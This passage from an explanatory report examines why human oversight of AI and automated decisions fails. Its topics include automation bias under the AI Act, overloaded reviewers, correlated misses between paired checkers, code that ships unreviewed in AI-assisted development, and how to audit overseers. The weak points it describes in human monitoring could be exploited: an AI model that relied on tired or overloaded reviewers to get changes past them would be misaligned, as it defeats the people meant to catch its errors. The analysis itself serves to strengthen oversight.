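Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 of the AI Act is wrong to require only the provider to enable awareness of automation bias. The provider controls some causes of the bias, such as the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls others, including workload, training and the choice of overseers. They propose reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that deployers share the duty wherever they control the causes. They call this interpretation plausible but do not claim that it is settled law.

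Providers may also treat the duty as a requirement to print a warning in the manual. Awareness has a limited effect, since the lesson about automation bias in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulator study reduced only one of the bias's two forms. A warning also doesn't give anyone more time. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the word "effectively" in Article 14 should be read as requiring providers to take measures that actually reduce the bias.

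This would be difficult to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision doesn't reveal what caused it. Suppose tests show that reviewers miss a certain kind of unfair rejection 20 per cent of the time when they work alone and 50 per cent of the time when they see the program's advice. If the advice never helps anyone catch such a rejection, it accounts for 30 of every 50 misses, so the probability that it caused any particular miss is 60 per cent. Nobody can calculate this without the tests, which Laux and Ruschemeier expect to cost too much in most disputes. They consider it more practical for experts to examine the working conditions and the records. For example, a log showing four seconds per application would suggest that the employee wasn't reading.

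To establish that an overseer was biased in accepting an output, a court would also need to know whether the output was wrong, and there may be no agreed answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider counts a result as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of men's. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75 per cent, which fails the provider's test. Inviting one more woman would have raised it to 100 per cent, so an overseer could reasonably decide that the figure means little. EU discrimination law, which relies more on context than on fixed ratios, might support that decision.

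Trying harder to prevent automation bias can make overseers too distrustful of the system. A provider that fears liability might design the interface to make overseers doubt every output. The deployer and the applicants would bear the consequences when overseers reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a preference for human mistakes over mistakes that shift power to machines.

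The duty does not apply to a system listed in Annex III if the provider concludes from its own assessment that the system isn't high-risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper review. But automation bias can make advice decisive even when the designer meant it only as support. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the AI Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the rules stay up to date, and to cover biases other than automation bias. They also point out that a company can comply with both articles of the Act and still make automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the SCHUFA test depends on how much weight the output carries in practice.

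### Authority, ability and intentions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has examined the behaviour models themselves. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve flawed assumptions, two about the technology, seven about how people and machines interact, and three about how people behave.

One is that overseers have the authority to decide. Its example is the algorithm that Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used to standardise grades in 2020. The algorithm gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and an external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it. However, that group advised on a whole system, which differs from reviewing single cases.

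The EDPS illustrates poor means of overriding a system with a Polish example that is closer to the employee's situation. Between 2014 and 2019, job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had the formal power to override the program. A better override button would not have helped them use it, because they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above.

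The EDPS also rejects the assumption that overseers are able to do the task. It cites the Tempe crash and Bainbridge's argument that people cannot check in real time a machine installed because it does the job better than they do. This limits what authority can achieve, because an employee who has no way to judge an applicant's score can only override it with a guess.

The assumption that overseers have fitting intentions is the hardest to assess. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared people's tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency, and sent out debt notices when the two differed. Staff were responsible for reviewing the notices, but they worked under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed notices without a proper review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes this as a misalignment of intentions. But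 the staff may not have wished anyone harm, and hiring kinder people under the same targets might have changed little.

Since the EDPS chose cases in which oversight failed, its list doesn't show how often each assumption is wrong. The list is more useful as a set of questions to ask before relying on an overseer. Where people rely heavily on a system's advice, the EDPS recommends that the organisation presume the system is making the decisions and apply effective oversight.

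### The moral crumple zone

An overseer with formal authority but little real control can still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The overseer absorbs the blame, which Elish says protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (quoted by the EDPS).

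One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little training for. One of them kept raising the nose until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning then stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to treat as valid, and sounded again when he correctly lowered the nose.

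A correct response within the first minute would probably have saved the aircraft, so the pilots had some control over the outcome. But they had no control over the sensors, the design of the warning or the training that left them unprepared. Elish argues that attributing the accident only to pilot error protects the organisations that did control these things.

The concept doesn't excuse every overseer. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. The company had created many of the conditions for the crash, but the operator had chosen to stream a television show. How much blame an overseer deserves depends on what they could have known and done at the time.

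Legal duties of oversight can make the problem worse. If the employee confirms a discriminatory rejection, the log records her name and the time of her click, but not that she had 500 decisions to get through that morning. A company that has given her the authority Article 26(2) requires, but no time to use it, can point to that authority when someone complains.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

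In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that the policies themselves are flawed. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials have discretion to override an algorithm, and some require that officials' involvement be meaningful.

Green's first objection is that the policies expect people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, but the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations often don't help. His second objection, which follows from the first, is that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed or controversial algorithm look acceptable, so an agency can adopt a system that it could not otherwise justify. When the system does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch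 the error. An ineffective safeguard may therefore be worse than none if the agency would not have adopted the system without it.

He proposes moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution, in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system. For example, a job centre that wanted to rely on advisers' overrides would first have to test whether advisers could identify the program's mistakes.

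Defenders of individual review can accept much of the evidence and still object. Testing before adoption covers only the situations that somebody anticipated. The EDPS lists many failures of human oversight, but still considers human judgement essential in unforeseen situations, provided the overseer has enough time and a suitable interface. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), also note that people in automated decisions serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as protecting the dignity of those affected. A rejected applicant may want a person to hear her case even if that person is no more accurate than the program. This defence doesn't help a company whose employee never reads the applications.

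Review also works better when the person affected asks for it. Suppose 2 per cent of rejections are wrong, and 30 per cent of wrongly rejected applicants contest the decision, compared with 1 per cent of the others. About 38 per cent of contested rejections are then wrong, so a reviewer has good reason to look closely, and the applicant can supply facts that the program didn't have. However, 70 per cent of wrongly rejected applicants never contest the decision. A right to contest decisions relies on a model of applicants' behaviour, because they must learn that a program rejected them, suspect a mistake and have the energy to object.

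Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which the EDPS summarises, is a partial reply to Green. It keeps human overseers but assumes they may be incompetent or biased. It would limit their terms of office, have several people decide together, publish tests of how well they perform, and allow people to challenge the results in court. Like Green, Laux would require organisations to justify a system's use. Green would also permit human oversight where evidence supports it, so the two disagree less than it may seem.

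Green's proposal also relies on assumptions about people. Officials who want a new system would write its justification, and members of the public would have to find time to examine it. His democratic review is designed for government, so it isn't easy to apply to a private employer. A test before adoption also measures only how overseers perform when the system is new to them. Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands less often late in a session than early in it, so an agency that tests its reviewers only in their first week may approve a safeguard that weakens by the end of the year.

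## Organisations that do not depend on one careful person

If one reviewer's attention weakens over the year, a second reviewer may catch what she misses. Suppose two employees review every deletion, either can refuse it, and each misses 30 per cent of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. More generally,

P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m)

where m is each reviewer's miss rate and r is the correlation between their errors. With r at 0.5, both miss 19.5 per cent. The second reviewer then lets through 65 per cent of the bad deletions that the first one missed, although her overall miss rate is only 30 per cent.

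Two reviewers can make correlated errors even if they never speak to each other. Suppose a quarter of bad deletions look routine, and each reviewer misses 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 30 per cent overall. If their errors were independent, 9 per cent of bad deletions would get past both, but 21 per cent do, because both reviewers tend to miss the ones that look routine.

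Two reviewers are more likely to make the same mistake if they share advice, training and displays. Both may believe the agent's label "safe to delete", or have learned on the same course that folders with "old" in the name are worthless. If the prompt doesn't show that a folder has no backup, neither will know. A second reviewer is more useful if she works from different information, such as a list of files that exist nowhere else, and decides before she sees the agent's advice or her colleague's answer.

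### Less effort when someone else checks

People may also put less effort into a task when they share it, which psychologists call social loafing. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) tested this with 36 participants in a simulated chemical plant control room. Alongside two other tasks, participants watched an automated system make 144 decisions and could verify each one by opening two readings. One group worked alone. The other believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same decisions and that only the pair's joint result counted.

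People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, and people with a partner each checked 85. Pairs covered 125 decisions between them, counting any that at least one partner had checked, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Two people checking independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from a partner. The automation never failed, so the results show how much people checked, not how well they would detect failures.

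In the two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring found 25 per cent fewer failures than people who worked alone, and pairs did no better than individuals. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, this gap largely disappeared and pairs did better. An organisation with two reviewers should therefore track their results separately, although this won't correct errors that come from shared information.

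Adding people can eventually make detection worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each extra person makes everyone less reliable. Suppose one person alone catches 90 per cent of failures, and each added colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. If their errors are independent, two people together catch about 94 per cent, four catch 91 per cent and five catch 83 per cent.

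### Second readers in breast screening

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, but several countries have too few radiologists to sustain this, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that even with two readers, the German programme detected only about 70 to 72 per cent of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Some of the undetected cancers may not have been visible at the time, in which case more readers would not have found them.

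The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which scans need a second reader. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, one radiologist read scans with a risk score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, the highest (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes this rule). The radiologists also used the AI to help them detect cancers.

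The final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), and the detection figures in the first row from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

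| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. If this counts readings, only about one scan in eight had a second reader.

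The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval was from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. This result meets the trial's standard for being no worse, which allowed an increase of up to 20 per cent, but does not establish a reduction. The headline "Fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is more definite than the evidence on interval cancers.

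Screening found a significantly larger share of cancers, mostly because it found 1.4 more per 1,000 women. Some of these extra cancers might never have caused harm, or the next screening might have found them in time. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that a real benefit is more likely, because most of them were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

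The trial changed both the number of readers and the help they received, so it can't show what a second reader contributes. It suggests that an organisation can concentrate second readings on riskier cases without a large loss, but the AI's weaknesses then determine which cases get less human attention. In the retrospective study that compared versions of the AI, the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to only 45 per cent of the scans from women who later had an interval cancer. Under the trial's rule, the other 55 per cent would have had one reader.

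Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI as a third reader and hid its results from the two radiologists. A high AI score sent the scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than double reading alone. This design prevents the AI from influencing the radiologists' first judgements, but it doesn't save them any reading.

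### Designing for overseers who may fail

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) takes its main idea from democratic theory. Elections, juries and courts make it safer to trust officials because they are designed without assuming that officials are competent or honest. Laux applies this idea to people who can influence an AI-supported decision before it takes effect and to those, such as auditors, who review it afterwards. Either group may lack competence or have bad incentives; an auditor, for example, may want another contract from the client.

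He proposes six principles, which the table applies to the company that scores job applicants:

| Principle | Possible application |
|---|---|
| Justification | Select trained reviewers, and test whether they catch wrong rejections before relying on them |
| Periodical mandates | Replace outside auditors after a fixed term |
| Collective decisions | Have several people decide difficult cases |
| Limited competence of institutions | Divide authority so that no single body controls all the reviewing |
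| Justiciability and accountability | Let rejected applicants appeal or go to court |
| Transparency | Publish how reviewers perform and whether AI assists them |

The principles can conflict. Rotation makes it harder for a client to win over an auditor, but each new auditor has to learn the system. Laux therefore suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of competence. He also warns that groups can amplify their members' errors instead of correcting them.

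Laux considers two people too few to pool judgements, which is a weakness in the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches. Two reviewers who disagree have no majority, so the organisation must decide in advance whether one objection is enough to block an action. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 per cent of bad deletions and refuses 2 per cent of harmless ones, with independent errors. If either of two reviewers can block a deletion, the pair misses 9 per cent of bad deletions and refuses about 4 per cent of harmless ones. If a majority of three decides, the group misses about 22 per cent of bad deletions but refuses only about 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. The better rule depends on how harmful a bad deletion is.

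Laux developed the principles mainly for public bodies and did not test them in a trial. He expects all of them to improve incentives, but is less sure that rotation, collective decisions and divided authority will improve competence. The experiments on shared monitoring support one part of the approach, because people checked more when they expected someone to look at their individual results.

### Making it easier to speak up

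Checking on overseers doesn't help much if one who notices a problem keeps quiet. In December 1978 a United Airlines aircraft ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem, and ten people died. The other two crew members had mentioned the fuel. Investigators concluded that they either didn't grasp how critical the fuel situation was or failed to get their concern across.

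Crew resource management, which United Airlines began teaching in 1981, trains captains to invite questions and junior crew to voice concerns. Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of such training in 2001. Participants generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but the researchers could not establish whether it made flying safer. Airline accidents are so rare that even a large effect would be hard to measure.

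Surgery provides more direct evidence because deaths are more common. In 2010 Neily and colleagues reported on a programme that adapted the aviation training for surgical teams in American veterans' hospitals. Annual surgical mortality fell by 18 per cent at 74 hospitals with the programme and by 7 per cent at 34 that had not yet started it. The researchers did not assign hospitals at random, and the programme also introduced briefings and checklists, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

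Confidential incident reporting encourages people to speak up after the event. In 1974 the crew of a TWA aircraft descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks before, but the warning reached only United's own pilots. The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it and removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

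Protection from punishment can greatly increase reporting. Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting by law in 2001. Naviair, the country's air traffic control provider, said controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase shows that controllers had known about many more incidents than they reported, but not that accidents became rarer. Voluntary reports can't show how common a hazard is, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent.

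These programmes treat overseers as a source of information, whereas Laux treats them as a possible source of failure. An organisation needs both views, but the second can undermine the first. If the payroll employee expects a report to lower her performance score, she won't admit that she approved 40 requests without reading them. The company could score her on test cases and keep her voluntary reports away from whoever decides her pay.

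### Time and staff

Reporting honestly that 40 requests went unread changes little if the reviewer still has only 20 minutes for 60 requests. Adding a colleague with another 20 minutes helps most if they divide the list. At a minute per check, they can then check 40 requests, or 67 per cent. If each instead picks 20 at random from the full list, some of their picks will probably overlap, and together they will cover only about 56 per cent on average. Having two people properly review every request would take six people with 20 minutes each.

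*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where output grew faster than the time for review. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging adds it to the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

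Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By the study's main estimate, AI increased them by a factor of about 1.5, so other changes may explain part of the doubling. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
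|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because volume also grew. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period there were 310 in the later one, so the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before.

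The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. Most of the extra work therefore went into the product instead of piling up. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality, though, because reviewers influence what gets merged and the review process had changed.

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are better evidence because they happen after merging. Their share declined slightly, but developers revert a faulty change only if someone notices the fault. A revert rate of 1 per cent could mean that 2 per cent of changes are faulty and developers catch half of them, or that 4 per cent are faulty and they catch a quarter. He and colleagues conclude that quality showed no sign of a sudden drop, but they can't rule out harm, since neither measure captures undetected defects or code that is hard to maintain. The automated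 reviewers may also have caught faults that people used to catch.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments than those from people. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) measured comments per line of code in pull requests that people reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for changes with traces of AI use and to 46 per cent for others.

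He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much and how thoroughly people review, as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. A company that does this can slow production when the review queue grows, instead of leaving reviewers to read less.

### How many decisions to re-examine

To find out what an overseer misses, an organisation can plant known bad cases or have an auditor re-examine a random sample of decisions. The number of bad cases it needs is about

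n = 1.96² × m(1 − m) / d²

where m is the expected miss rate and d is the acceptable margin of error, with 95 per cent confidence. For a miss rate of about 30 per cent, a margin of 10 percentage points takes 81 bad cases, and a margin of 5 points takes 323.

Planting provides those cases directly. An auditor who re-examines decisions at random would have to go through about 8,100 to find 81 bad ones if 1 per cent are bad, and about 81,000 if 0.1 per cent are. If the payroll employee decides on 10,000 deletions a year and 100 are bad, re-examining all 10,000 gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. A small organisation therefore can't measure one overseer's miss rate precisely from real cases alone, but it can pool results from several overseers or sample more heavily where it expects harm.

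The calculation assumes that the auditor makes no mistakes. Suppose the employee stops 70 of 100 bad deletions, and the auditor also misses 30 per cent, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. On average, the auditor finds only 10.5 of the 30 she missed. The company then knows of 80.5 bad deletions and estimates her miss rate at 13 per cent, less than half the true figure. Planted cases avoid this problem because the company already knows which deletions are bad.

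Finding out that a problem exists takes fewer audits than measuring its size. If a share f of cases would fail an audit, n random audits have a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that a 90 per cent chance requires 9 audits when a quarter of cases would fail, and 45 when 5 per cent would.

They propose such audits for AI companies, to test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and, at short notice, ask its contributors to explain it without AI assistance. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had corrected the gaps. The auditors would rotate, as Laux recommends, and the company could not discipline people for failing, a protection similar to those in aviation.

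Bodkin and colleagues have not yet piloted the idea, and their grading criteria are untested. A pass would show only that someone can explain the work when an auditor asks. A reviewer who passed could still approve a bad change if she had 60 others to check that day.
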